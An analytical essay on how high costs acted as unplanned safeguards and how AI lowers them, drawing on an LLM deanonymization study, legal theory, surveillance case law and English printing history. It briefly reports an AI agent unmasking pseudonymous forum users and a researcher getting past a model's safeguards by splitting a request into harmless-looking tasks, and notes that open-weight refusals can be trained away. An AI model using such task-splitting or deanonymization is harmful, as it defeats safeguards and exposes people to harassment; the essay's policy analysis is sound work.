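# Cost barriers as unintended safety controls, and what happens when AI removes them

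## How a high cost can do the work of a rule

A cost barrier is a requirement for money, time, skill, equipment or helpers that keeps people from attempting an act. Some harmful or disruptive acts stayed rare mainly because of such barriers, although nobody had designed the barriers as safeguards. Flooding the book trade with new titles required months of writing for each one, and making a convincing film of an event that never happened required something like a studio. Making a dangerous virus required training and a laboratory, and breaking into a well-defended computer network required specialists, who were scarce. Artificial intelligence (AI) lowers many of these barriers, which raises the question of whether deliberate controls (rules, checks, fees, limits or technical blocks introduced to prevent harm) can replace them.

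### An act that was rare because it was expensive

Many people post online under a pseudonym, and in the United States few laws stop a stranger from working out who they are. Lurie's *The Construction of Doxxing in Judicial Opinions* reports that fourteen states have passed laws against doxxing since 2018. It defines doxxing as publishing someone's personal information online without permission, with the intent that third parties harass them. The online legal guide *Doxxing Laws* reports that close to half of the states have criminal laws against sharing identifying details in order to intimidate, harass or frighten. Both descriptions cover only publishing or sharing for a bad purpose, so they exclude someone who identifies a stranger and keeps the answer to himself.

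Pseudonymous posters stayed anonymous mostly because identifying them took so much work. Researchers had known for decades that a few facts can single a person out. Zip code, birth date and gender are enough for 87% of Americans. But *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that older methods needed either tidy data, such as tables of film ratings, or long work by a skilled investigator, which investigators saved for valuable targets. They could unmask almost anyone, but unmasking everyone would have taken too much work. This protection is called "practical obscurity".

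To test whether it still holds, the team collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names and links, and an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) then searched the web for the person behind each description. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where an investigator might have needed hours. These people had never tried to hide, so they were easier targets than most. A harder test used partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers judged that the agent identified 9 of 33, but they had no answer key to check against.

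Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to cost rather than superhuman ability, because the agent relied on clues that a good investigator would also have noticed. The two are hard to separate, though. In a larger experiment, they matched LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, accepting only one wrong match in a hundred. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the true matches, and the AI pipeline found 45.1%. In principle, a large enough team of investigators could have done the same, but nobody would have paid for it, so the forum's users were about as well protected as if it had been impossible.

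### Lessig's four regulators

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) argued in *The Law of the Horse* that law, social norms, markets and architecture all regulate behaviour. Law and social norms both work through the threat of punishment after the fact. The state punishes people for breaking the law, while the community punishes them for breaking norms, as when people frown on a racist's joke. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it or, online, the software and hardware. Lessig cannot see through walls, for example, which limits his snooping, and he cannot lift large objects, which limits what he can steal. The net regulation of any act is the sum of all four constraints, which can support or undercut one another.

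His example of pornography and children shows how much a law can depend on architecture without anyone noticing. In a shop, law, norms and price all help to keep children from buying pornography. These work because a child cannot easily pass for an adult, so the seller knows whom to refuse. On the internet of 1999, the seller could not tell who was a child, so the rule became very hard to apply even though the law and norms were the same.

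Lessig argued that the internet can be regulated because people wrote its code and can rewrite it, and a government can push them to. If he is right, technology may be able to restore a barrier it has removed, although somebody now has to decide to do so and pay for it.

### Surden's latent structural constraints

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) took up the same category but renamed it "structure", because "architecture" suggests that somebody designed it. He divided it into two kinds. An explicit structural constraint is a barrier that people build to stop a certain act, such as a fence or encryption. A latent structural constraint is a cost that arises from the state of technology and limits conduct, though nobody designed it to.

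Paper court records are one of his examples. They were public, and they contained social security numbers and financial details. But to find a particular person's details, someone had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files, and read through what might be thousands of pages. That was enough work to prevent routine searching. The protection ended when searchable court documents appeared on public websites, though no legislature had voted to remove it.

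Surden describes the loss in terms of rights. He borrows from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom a person holds a negative right when others have a duty to refrain from something. Surden argues that if a cost makes others refrain just as reliably, people hold something that functions like a right, and policymakers should ask what law they would have needed if the act had been cheap. Supporters of a new rule can then present it as the continuation of an old protection, which is easier to win than a new one. But a cost may prevent something that nobody wanted prevented, and Surden grants that whether people have a real interest in keeping such details in the court records obscure is a separate question of policy.

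Policymakers overlook latent constraints because costs, unlike privacy statutes, aren't written into law, and few people ask what is limiting an unwanted behaviour while it stays rare. The lack of a law is therefore weak evidence of what a society wanted. Legislators may have chosen to leave an interest unprotected, or the matter may never have come up.

Surden argues that structural constraints are strong because they prevent behaviour instead of punishing it, and that this is also why their protection can vanish suddenly. Drivers can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but they cannot exceed 100 miles an hour in a car whose computer prevents it, even with no police to enforce the limit. Such constraints tend to block the behaviour while the barrier stands and leave it unhindered once the barrier falls, so a technology that removes the barrier removes all of the regulation at once.

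This fits the car's computer better than the court records. Surden himself says that a determined person could always search the files, and a cost of that kind discourages searches more than it prevents them. He writes in one place that latent constraints weaken "gradually" and in others that the loss is abrupt. Both can be true if the cost falls steadily but each person acts only once it drops below what the act is worth to them. The change is then sudden if many people have similar thresholds and gradual if they do not.

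A high cost blocks harmless acts as well as harmful ones. The trouble of searching court files hindered identity thieves, but it must have hindered local historians too. Language barriers are a clearer case, and few people would want to bring them back. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, defends friction (any effort, delay or expense that stands between wanting to do something and doing it) as a restraint on governments, but points out that language barriers shut citizens out of public debate and public services, and that AI translation helps to let them in.

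For this reason Surden does not recommend copying the old barrier. His principle of "least constraint" is that society should keep preventing the conduct it knows to be undesirable and permit the rest. He reduces the analysis to three questions: which cost the new technology lowers, which unwanted behaviour that cost was holding back, and what else could hold that behaviour back without restricting the technology's other uses.

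The last of these is much the hardest, because the old cost applied to every investigator, whatever the purpose, while its replacement has to separate good uses from bad. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites could limit how fast anyone collects user data, and that AI companies could watch for attempts to unmask people. They are pessimistic about what the companies can do, because their own method for unmasking people consists of summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks like ordinary use.

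### Whom a cost stops

A high cost excludes people who lack the means. A stalker without an investigator's skill, or the money to hire one, could not unmask a target however badly he wanted to. This barrier never stopped state security services, and it stops everyone else only until they can afford to get past it.

Cost also discourages people who could pay but have little at stake. Someone annoyed by an anonymous comment will not spend a week finding out who wrote it, but might well spend two dollars. Similarly, an advertiser may value linking a forum post to a customer record, but not enough to justify hours of skilled work. Such people probably far outnumber determined attackers, so the first effect of a fall in price is likely to be more attempts by them to identify anonymous writers.

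People with both the means and the motive may still need the help of a gatekeeper, a person or firm that can refuse to cooperate. Printers, film studios, DNA suppliers and private detectives are all gatekeepers, though nobody appointed them to protect the public. They refuse out of conscience or because they fear a lawsuit or scandal, and their refusal can stop even a rich client.

When one person with a computer can do the whole job, those refusals disappear unless the AI company refuses instead, which it does to some extent. In the test on the scientists' interviews, the agent refused or abstained in 22 of the 33 cases. But an earlier researcher using the same interviews had already got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

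### Which costs AI lowers

The money cost of AI work is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) track the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the cost of AI is falling four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing, one of the costs that Surden (2007) called a fragile protection of privacy.

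The decline slows over time. Just after AI first reaches a given level of performance, the cost of that level falls by 66% a quarter, and two years later by 32% a quarter. A barrier that depends on the price of AI therefore weakens fastest when regulators have had the least time to prepare. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for fixed performance, and finds that the cost of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. An act that needs the best model may therefore stay expensive for a while, but at either rate of decline it would not stay so for long. If the cost of unmasking an account followed Epoch AI's trend, it would fall from $1–$4 in early 2026 to 8–31 cents a year later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy, and a real act also involves failed attempts, checking, and often work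 away from the computer.

AI reduces the time an act takes by speeding up reading, searching and writing, but it does little to shorten waits such as the time cells take to grow. It can also supply knowledge that an expert could write down, but it is less clear how far it can supply tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and written instructions do not fully convey.

Whether equipment remains a barrier depends on whether the act happens on a computer. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the most advanced models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control, so this lag also limits how long an AI company can control access to any one ability. Laboratory instruments are physical, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts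 that anything physical in scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than anything digital.

The need for accomplices may be the cost barrier that people think about least. Someone who needs human helpers has to find and pay them, and they can back out or go to the police. In October 2026 Epoch AI suggested that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Agents can replace helpers who do research, writing or programming, but not someone who has to carry a package. Agents may also refuse, but the user of an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away, and no company is in a position to notice.

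### Kinds of evidence

Legal and economic theory can predict who will act when a cost falls, but not how many. The histories of publishing and film show real outcomes over long periods, but prices, laws and audiences all changed together. Observers of AI tools in public use can count what people do with them, but miss uses that leave no trace. Controlled trials can isolate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other resources, though for safety the volunteers usually work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. Researchers can place test orders to learn whether a supplier's screening catches them, but this doesn't show how many real attackers the screening deters. Cost measurements show how much an act costs, not whether anyone wants to commit it. Studies of obstacles that someone added on purpose come closest to showing whether a deliberate control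 can replace a lost cost barrier. Their weakness is that researchers will miss displacement, the movement of unwanted activity to another supplier, place or method, if they watch only the place where the obstacle was added.

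## What theory predicts when the cost falls

Economists who study crime usually treat the cost of an act and the punishment for it as parts of one sum. In a simple version of their model, a person attempts an act if

pB > C + qF

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B is what success would be worth to that person, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Time, effort and disgrace all count, at whatever the person would pay to avoid them. A cost barrier works through C. Most laws work through q and F, while locks and filters work through p.

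### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people would gain from a harmful act if it succeeded. Their gains are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, nobody faces punishment, and each person tries at most once. At first an attempt costs $9,000 and succeeds one time in ten, so it makes sense only for the 1,000 people who would gain more than $90,000. They all try, and 100 succeed.

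AI then cuts the cost to $50 and doubles the chance of success. An attempt now makes sense for anyone who would gain more than $250 from succeeding. That is 9,975 people, of whom 1,995 succeed. Attempts rise tenfold and successes twentyfold, although nobody has become more malicious.

| | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | $9,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
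| Only the cost falls | 10% | $50 | 9,950 | 995 |
| Only the chance of success rises | 20% | $9,000 | 5,500 | 1,100 |
| Both change | 20% | $50 | 9,975 | 1,995 |

Doubling the chance of success does slightly more damage by itself than removing nearly all of the cost, because it draws in more people and makes each of them more likely to succeed. Someone who measured only the fall in cost would predict 995 successes, half the true figure.

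To get back to 100 successes through punishment, the state has to deter all but 500 people, since a fifth of attempts succeed. Those 500 would each gain more than $95,000 from success, so an attempt is worth at least $19,000 to them. The expected penalty, qF, has to be $18,950 per attempt, more than twice the $8,950 by which the cost fell. If the police catch one offender in a hundred, the penalty F has to be $1.895 million.

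To have the same effect, a screen, such as a check on customers or their orders, would have to stop about 95% of attempts. It would work almost entirely by blocking people rather than discouraging them, because 9,500 people would still find a $50 attempt worthwhile even if everyone knew about the screen.

### Where the example could mislead

The assumption that each person tries only once matters a great deal, because someone who loses $50 on a failed try can more easily afford to try again than someone who loses $9,000. Suppose people can try as often as they like, and every try has the same independent chance of getting past the 95% screen. Each try then has a 1% chance of success, so a success costs $5,000 on average, and all 9,500 people who value it at more than that keep trying until they succeed. With unlimited tries at the old cost, 1,000 people would have succeeded, and a screen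 would have to stop 99.7% of attempts to match that. Retrying doesn't help, though, if the screen catches the same request every time, or if the supplier recognises people it has already turned away.

The results also depend on the assumption that gains are evenly spread. Suppose instead that 9,900 people are casual, with gains between nothing and $1,000, and only 100 are serious, with gains of up to $100,000. Before AI there are 10 attempts and one success. Afterwards there are about 7,500 attempts and 1,500 successes. This is a far worse deterioration than in the first example, but it is also much easier to undo, because a fee of $150 per attempt deters all the casual people and leaves about 20 successes. The model does not establish which population is closer to reality for any given act, though experiments with added friction can help to settle it.

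Few people calculate like this. Some would refuse to do harm whatever they stood to gain. If nine in ten refused, every count in the table would fall to a tenth, but attempts would still grow by the same factor. Others won't hear for some time that the price has fallen, so attempts will probably rise more slowly than the model predicts. The gain may also shrink as an act becomes common, as it would for the thousandth seller of the same fake product. But at $50 a try, halving everyone's gain would only reduce attempts from 9,975 to 9,950.

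Costs fall for defenders as well. If they use AI to push attackers' chance of success back down to 10%, there are 995 successes, half as many as without the new defences but still about ten times the original number. This is because the defence cancels the attackers' improvement in skill but not the fall in their costs. To get back to 100 successes by this route alone, defenders would have to cut the chance of success to about 1%, but AI may also help investigators catch more offenders.

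### The price of following a suspect

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates C in dollars for federal agents secretly tracking a suspect's movements. An FBI agent costs about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. One car is easy to notice or lose, so a covert pursuit takes about five, with an agent in each, and costs $275 an hour with fuel. A radio beeper on the suspect's car reduces the team to two agents, but they still have to stay within a few miles of the car.

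With a GPS tracker, agents don't have to follow the suspect. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month. Including the agents' time, the total is $240, whether the tracking lasts a day or four weeks. If they track the suspect through the phone company instead, they don't have to go to the car either.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
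|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone company's records | $1.25–$5.21 | $0.04–$4.17 |

Following someone with five cars for 28 days costs $184,800, or 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker. Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance* gives a ratio of 28, which is the figure for a single day. These are marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more case. They leave out buying the equipment and reading the data, which may be considerable work when the police track many people.

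Bankston and Soltani use the prices to turn Surden's idea of latent constraints into a legal test. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and whether something counts as a search often depends on whether it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They propose that a new surveillance technique violates that expectation if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. This would explain why the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a beeper on public roads in the 1980s but objected to GPS tracking in 2012. The beeper cost about 40% as much as a covert pursuit, while GPS cost at most a tenth as much as the beeper.

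They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. The model suggests a deeper problem, because the effect of a price cut depends on how many people would pay the new price but not the old one. In the worked example, with the chance of success fixed at 10%, a tenfold cut from $9,000 to $900 raises attempts from 1,000 to 9,100. The next tenfold cut, to $90, adds only 810, yet the rule treats both cuts alike. The rule also compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive fivefold cuts might never trigger it, although together they make the act 25 times cheaper.

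Still, a court can check a ratio of prices, but it can't get a list of everyone the police would have liked to follow. Bankston and Soltani also offer the rule as only one factor among several. Their one figure bearing on quantity is that the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use when the Court ruled in 2012. Following that many people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 in the whole bureau.

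### A warrant in place of a cost

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered one such tracker. FBI agents had attached it to Antoine Jones's car and recorded his movements for 28 days, violating two conditions of their warrant. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device to his property, so its reasoning doesn't protect someone whom the police track through his own phone.

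Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on cost. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important case could have justified. People therefore expected the police not to do it, and he concluded that long-term GPS tracking violated that expectation in most investigations. He left open whether this was also true for extraordinary crimes, since the police might have tracked those suspects for as long using older methods. In the model's terms, these are the cases where B was always large enough to justify the cost.

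Justice Sotomayor agreed about long-term tracking, so five justices shared that view, though it did not become a binding rule. She added that GPS tracking is secret as well as cheap, so it escapes two ordinary checks on the police, limited resources and community hostility. Because the secrecy lowers q while the technology lowers C, a model in which only the cost changes would understate how far the restraint on the police had weakened.

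A Supreme Court majority used the cost argument six years later, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, and the records placed the phone near four robberies. The prosecutors had a court order, which required only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get such records, and a warrant requires probable cause. The Court quoted Alito's passage on cost and called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with traditional methods.

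Cost was only one of the Supreme Court's reasons. The phone location records were also detailed, covered nearly everyone with a phone, and went back as much as five years. Access to past records did more than make surveillance cheaper, because no number of agents could go back and follow a suspect's earlier movements. The Court did not adopt a tenfold test or any other cost ratio, and it called its decision narrow. It did not question the use of security cameras, and it took no position on tracking phones in real time.

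The Supreme Court has since gone further, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of the building at the time, and then for two hours of location data on some of them. The Court ruled that this too was a search, and rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to count. According to CyberScoop, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a new technology should not change what people could reasonably expect to keep from the government. Her reasoning is close to Surden's argument, though it concerns only what people expected and not what the information would once have cost to obtain.

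A warrant requirement replaces the old barrier of money and staff with one of evidence. An officer with good evidence in a minor robbery can now track a phone cheaply, which a police budget would once have ruled out, but an officer with a large budget and only a hunch cannot. Evidence is a better way to sort investigations than cost was, and the warrant requirement comes about as close as any example to Surden's ideal of blocking bad uses while permitting the rest.

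The Supreme Court's ruling in *Carpenter v. United States* still has critics who think it blocks good uses of personal records. Alito (2018) dissented, although the ruling drew on his own earlier argument, and predicted that it would do "far more harm than good." He argued that an order to hand over documents is much less intrusive than a physical search, and that investigations of terrorism and corruption would stall if every such order required probable cause. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in his own dissent (reproduced by FindLaw), found it illogical that the police would need a warrant for a week of cell tower records but not for months of someone's credit card records. The majority replied that ordinary orders for documents would remain available in most investigations, and that the police could act without a warrant in emergencies such as bomb threats and child abductions.

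How well the limit works depends on what happens to officers who ignore it. Judges usually exclude the evidence, but they may admit it under the good-faith exception if the officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. According to the Federalist Society's summary of Alito's dissent in *Chatrie*, he argued that this exception would have let the evidence in whatever the Court decided about the search. If he was right, the police in that case faced a penalty, F, close to zero.

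Google had meanwhile raised C again. Resch reports in *Beyond Geofence Warrants* that in December 2023 the company announced it would move location histories from its own servers to encrypted storage on users' phones, where it could not read them. The police could then no longer get everyone's data from a single company. A Lawfare commentary suggests that, unless legislatures fill the gaps, Google may turn out to have restrained the police better than the federal courts did. However, a company can reverse a design decision more easily than a court can reverse a constitutional ruling.

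Police surveillance is also an unusually favourable case for replacing a cost with a law. Police officers have names and employers, and they usually want to use what they find in court, where a judge can ask how they got it. A stranger who uses an AI agent to unmask an anonymous writer never has to explain himself, and the Fourth Amendment does not apply to him because it restrains only the government. For people like him, q may be tiny, and a law would then need an enormous F to have much effect.

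### Friction that systems depend on

The harms discussed so far come from attempts that succeed. In *Levels of Friction* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes largely about AI, describes systems that could break under the number of attempts alone. He sorts acts into seven levels, from automatic (level 0) to physically impossible (level 6). Level 1 acts are legal and easy, and level 2 acts are available but annoying. He argues that AI is moving many acts from level 2 to level 1 or even 0, and that some of the annoyance was "load bearing", meaning that an institution relied on it.

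Lawsuits are one of Mowshowitz's examples. Suing someone is slow and expensive, so few people with a grievance do it, and the courts have adapted to that. If AI prepared the paperwork, many more people could sue or credibly threaten to. Obscure legal duties that nobody had bothered to enforce would begin to matter, and the courts might not cope with the volume. AI would also make defending a suit cheaper, but Mowshowitz calls this "a highly incomplete solution" without explaining in detail why.

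In the model, better defence lowers the chance that a bad lawsuit succeeds, but a claimant who can file for $50 will often file anyway. In the worked example, cutting the chance of success from 20% to 10% roughly halves the number of successes, but attempts fall only from 9,975 to 9,950. A court has to deal with every attempt, including the hopeless ones. The same would be true of anyone whose main burden is reading what other people send.

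Job applications show a different kind of dependence, because applying used to be tiresome enough that an application was some evidence of real interest. Mowshowitz reports that this is largely no longer true in software, where AI-assisted applications flood the public portals and candidates have to find routes that still take some effort. In the worked example, a $9,000 attempt showed that a person valued success at more than $90,000, while a $50 attempt shows only that they value it at more than $250. Sincere applicants still apply, but the employer has lost an easy way to identify them.

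He also thinks people are slow to exploit an opening, but that norms change quickly once enough of them have noticed it. The model does not represent time, so it neither supports nor contradicts this. If he is right, a year or two of little change after a price falls is weak evidence that the lost barrier did not matter.

Mowshowitz's essay argues from examples and has no measurements of its own. Its closest example to a natural experiment is sports gambling in the United States, where participation "exploded" once people could easily bet on their phones. But advertising spread across billboards and broadcasts at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the growth came from convenience. The courts are also limited as evidence, because Mowshowitz is predicting what will happen to them. His argument is strongest where each attempt takes up someone else's time, and weaker where the recipient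 can ignore it without losing any time.

He would usually replace a lost friction with a different one, and he prefers fees to chores because someone receives the fee, while nobody gains from an hour spent on hold. Both enter the model as C and discourage the same people if they are equally unpleasant, so the model gives no reason on this point to prefer the chore.

### Whom the old cost kept out

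Mowshowitz's first principle is that more friction is bad by default. He wants far less of it for building houses, developing drugs and connecting clean energy to the grid. Cost barriers are also unfair, because neither a person's wealth nor how much they stand to gain has much to do with whether they mean harm.

The model is incomplete because it assumes that anyone can find $9,000 if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose that half of the 10,000 people cannot, and that wealth is unrelated to how much a person would gain. Before AI there are then 500 attempts instead of 1,000, all from the richer half. If the act is harmful, only better-off people can commit it. If it is a lawsuit, a tenant with a good claim gets nothing while a landlord with a bad one can afford to go to court. The flood of lawsuits that Mowshowitz expects would include many that people were always entitled to bring.

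Replacing effort with a fee doesn't remove the unfairness. One reader, commenting on Zvi's essay, accepts the preference for friction that wastes nothing but points out that a charge always weighs more on people with less money. Time and energy are probably spread more evenly than wealth, although someone with two jobs may have little of either to spare. But a form that takes an hour to fill in no longer deters someone whose AI agent can fill it in, while that person still has to pay a $20 fee. Institutions that want a barrier to survive AI will therefore be tempted to charge fees, which are hardest on the poor.

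Cost barriers also protect those who have already paid the cost. A company with a legal department can file another lawsuit for much less than a newcomer can, and a studio that owns its cameras can make another film for less. In the model, these incumbents have a lower C than everyone else. They lose this advantage when the barrier falls, so they have a motive to describe it as a safeguard whether or not it prevented harm. Surden's second question, about which unwanted behaviour the cost was preventing, is a useful test of such claims.

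The loss of good uses is easier to quantify. The worked example can include another 10,000 people who would gain just as much from the same act but do no harm by it. The old cost stopped 9,000 people in each group. When it falls, harmful and harmless successes each rise by 1,895. The harmless group is then about $99 million better off, after subtracting what all its members spend on their attempts. If the wrongdoers' own gains don't count, the old barrier was worth keeping only if each additional harmful success would do more than about $52,000 of damage. A fake product review does far less damage than that, but the release of a dangerous virus could do far more.

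A fee high enough to bring harmful successes back down to 100 would also cut harmless attempts to 500, half as many as under the old cost. A screen that stopped 95% of harmful attempts and wrongly stopped half of the harmless ones would still let through nearly 5,000 harmless attempts, compared with 1,000 before AI. A deliberate control can therefore make many mistakes and still let through more harmless attempts than the old cost did, provided that it can tell the two groups apart at all and that the people it rejects cannot simply try again.

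## The historical record in publishing

Parliament lowered barriers to printing in England in two well-documented cases. In 1695 it ended the legal limit on the number of printing presses, although nobody had invented a cheaper press. In 1836 it cut the tax on newspapers by about two-thirds. The web later removed most of the remaining cost of publishing, and courts and legislators had to decide who was legally responsible for what people posted.

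### Few presses, by cost and by law

A seventeenth-century printer needed a press, a large stock of metal type and skilled workers. Two workers could print about 250 sheets an hour at best. Paper was usually the biggest expense, and somebody had to pay for it before the first copy sold. These costs kept the trade small, and most of it was in London, where the government could watch it.

The Crown relied on law as well as cost to control printing. In 1557 it gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild of 97 freemen, a monopoly on most English printing, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*. The Crown wanted to stop "seditious and heretical books," and the guild had its own reason to hunt for illegal presses, because they competed with its members.

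The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* required nearly every book to be licensed before it was printed. Senior judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed works on politics and recent history, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed most of the rest. Apart from the king's printers and those of the universities, the Act allowed only 20 master printers and four makers of type. Most master printers could keep two presses and former heads of the guild could keep three, so the 20 normally had no more than 60 presses in total. Each master printer had to pledge £300 that he would print only licensed books.

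Parliament evidently thought that presses were too easy to get. A joiner and a smith could build one, so the Act fined anyone who made a press or cast type without first telling the Stationers. Parliament also blamed much of the illegal "secret Printing in corners" on printers who could not find work, so it required any master printer without a journeyman (a trained employee) to hire one who asked, even if there was no work for him.

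Licensing worked badly. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) cites a historian who examined 458 of the items printed in 1668 and found a licence on only 52, though some of the others were exempt. Licensers were unpaid, and one complained that he had to read six or eight hours a day to keep up. The government still found the rule useful, because it could easily bring a charge against any unlicensed book it disliked for other reasons.

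The guild was not a reliable enforcer either. Its booksellers wanted many printers competing to print cheaply, while its printers wanted few. Gatekeepers can more easily refuse harmful work when they have enough legitimate work. The printers hinted at this in 1663, when they asked the king for a company of their own and suggested that with a monopoly they would no longer need to print treason to make a living.

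### After the licences ended

Parliament let the Act lapse in May 1695, and historians disagree about why. Hannah Barker describes two views, that the government was busy with other matters and that the system was too inefficient to keep. Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, gives principle a larger role, citing a memorandum that the philosopher John Locke sent to friends in Parliament. Locke argued that people should be free to print whatever they might say aloud, and should answer for it afterwards if it broke the law. He also complained that the Stationers' monopoly made books expensive. Barker notes that London's printers wanted regulation to continue because it protected their trade.

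| | Before the lapse | After the lapse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing presses in London | 50 in 1695 | 150 in 1705 | Kazan |
| Titles published in a year | 1,749 on average in 1691–94 | 3,001 in 1715 | Robertson |
| Newspapers outside London | None | Over 20 by the early 1720s | Barker |

The title counts are hard to interpret because politics changed at the same time. They peaked in 1715, the year of a rebellion in support of the exiled Stuart kings, and fell to 2,112 by 1718. That was only 21% above the average for the early 1690s, but printers were already busy in those years because the revolution of 1688 and the Toleration Act of 1689 had started many quarrels in print. The count for 1686 was just 1,389. Robertson also thinks that a law of 1694 requiring frequent elections encouraged political pamphlets, and that a law of 1716 making elections rarer discouraged them.

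The timing of new presses and newspapers is better evidence that the lapse of licensing mattered. According to Kazan, a printer had set up in Bristol by the end of May 1695, and three newspapers had joined the official *London Gazette* by the end of the year. Gale notes that newspapers also multiplied when licensing broke down in 1641. The historian Jeremy Black explains that new papers could appear so quickly after 1695 because a printer who already owned a press could try out a newspaper and, if it failed, go back to other work.

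The hand press had hardly changed, so the tripling of London's presses suggests that the law had limited printing more than cost had. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an act becomes cheaper. It is more informative about deliberate controls, and suggests that restricting printing to a few workshops held it back more effectively than requiring officials to read every book. But nobody has a full count of the secret presses, so the restriction may have been less effective than the figures suggest.

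### Punishment after publication

Supporters of licensing objected that punishment would come too late. In a 1699 pamphlet that Robertson quotes, one of them wrote that licensing stops a dangerous book at its source, whereas penal laws may act only "when the Infection is propagated to a considerable Degree." Surden later drew the same distinction between preventing conduct and punishing it.

The government now relied mainly on the law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to publish words that tended to bring the government into contempt. Printers and publishers were liable as well as authors, so a writer still had to find someone with a press who would share the risk. In 1714 the pamphleteer John Oldmixon argued that this law was enough, because the state could always find the printer. He added that pamphlets work slowly, and that one often spoils the effect of another.

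Oldmixon's argument depended on the cost of printing. A printer had premises, equipment and employees, so he was fairly easy to find and had much to lose. In the economic model, the expense that made C high also raised q, the chance of getting caught. Anyone who could print without premises, equipment or employees would avoid both the expense and the added risk of getting caught.

Enforcement became harder even against printers. Within weeks of the lapse, the government's lawyers advised that it could no longer issue general warrants to search houses for presses. Punishments could still be severe, and John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old apprentice, was hanged for printing a pamphlet supporting the Stuarts. But the number of titles stayed well above its 1680s level, so the threat of punishment did not bring back the old scarcity.

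The counts can show that a control reduced publishing, but not whether it prevented harm. In the summer of 1695 a secretary of state complained that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts," but the authorities included denying the Trinity and criticising the king's standing army among the harms of the press. In 1697 a Middlesex grand jury brought a charge against Locke's book *The Reasonableness of Christianity*, which hardly anyone would now want to suppress. A fall in publishing may therefore have meant less public debate and no less harm.

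The Statute of Anne (1710) addressed a narrower offense, printing someone else's book without permission. The Licensing Act had protected the Stationers' rights in the books they registered, and when it lapsed nobody was sure whether those rights survived. History of Information's *The End of Pre-Publication Censorship Stimulates Newspapers and Other Publishing in England* describes provincial and foreign printers undercutting London's booksellers. The statute gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, 14 years of exclusive printing, and another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got 21 years. An offender lost the copies and owed a penny for every sheet, half to the Crown and half to whoever sued.

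Under this system no official had to read anything. The owners of books had a financial reason to look for pirated copies and could recognise them. The statute did not restrict any other printing, which is close to Surden's principle of least constraint. Private enforcement works less well for harms spread over many people, because no single victim has much reason to sue, or for harms that money cannot undo.

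### A tax on news

In 1712 Parliament began to tax newspapers, and every copy had to carry an official stamp. Barbara Hammond, in *A Cheap Press*, describes the tax as initially a way to raise revenue, along with new duties on soap and linen. By 1815 the rate had reached four pence, and an ordinary paper cost seven. Most publishers got a 20% discount, according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, so they paid 3.2 pence in tax, or 46% of the price.

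By then the tax was also a political barrier. In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett avoided it by publishing a cheap edition of his *Political Register* without news, which sold for two pence and reached a circulation of about 40,000. Parliament extended the tax to such cheap political papers in 1819. After that, the *Register* cost at least six pence, and The Peel Web reports that its readership fell immediately. The tax had the effect its supporters wanted on publishers who obeyed the law.

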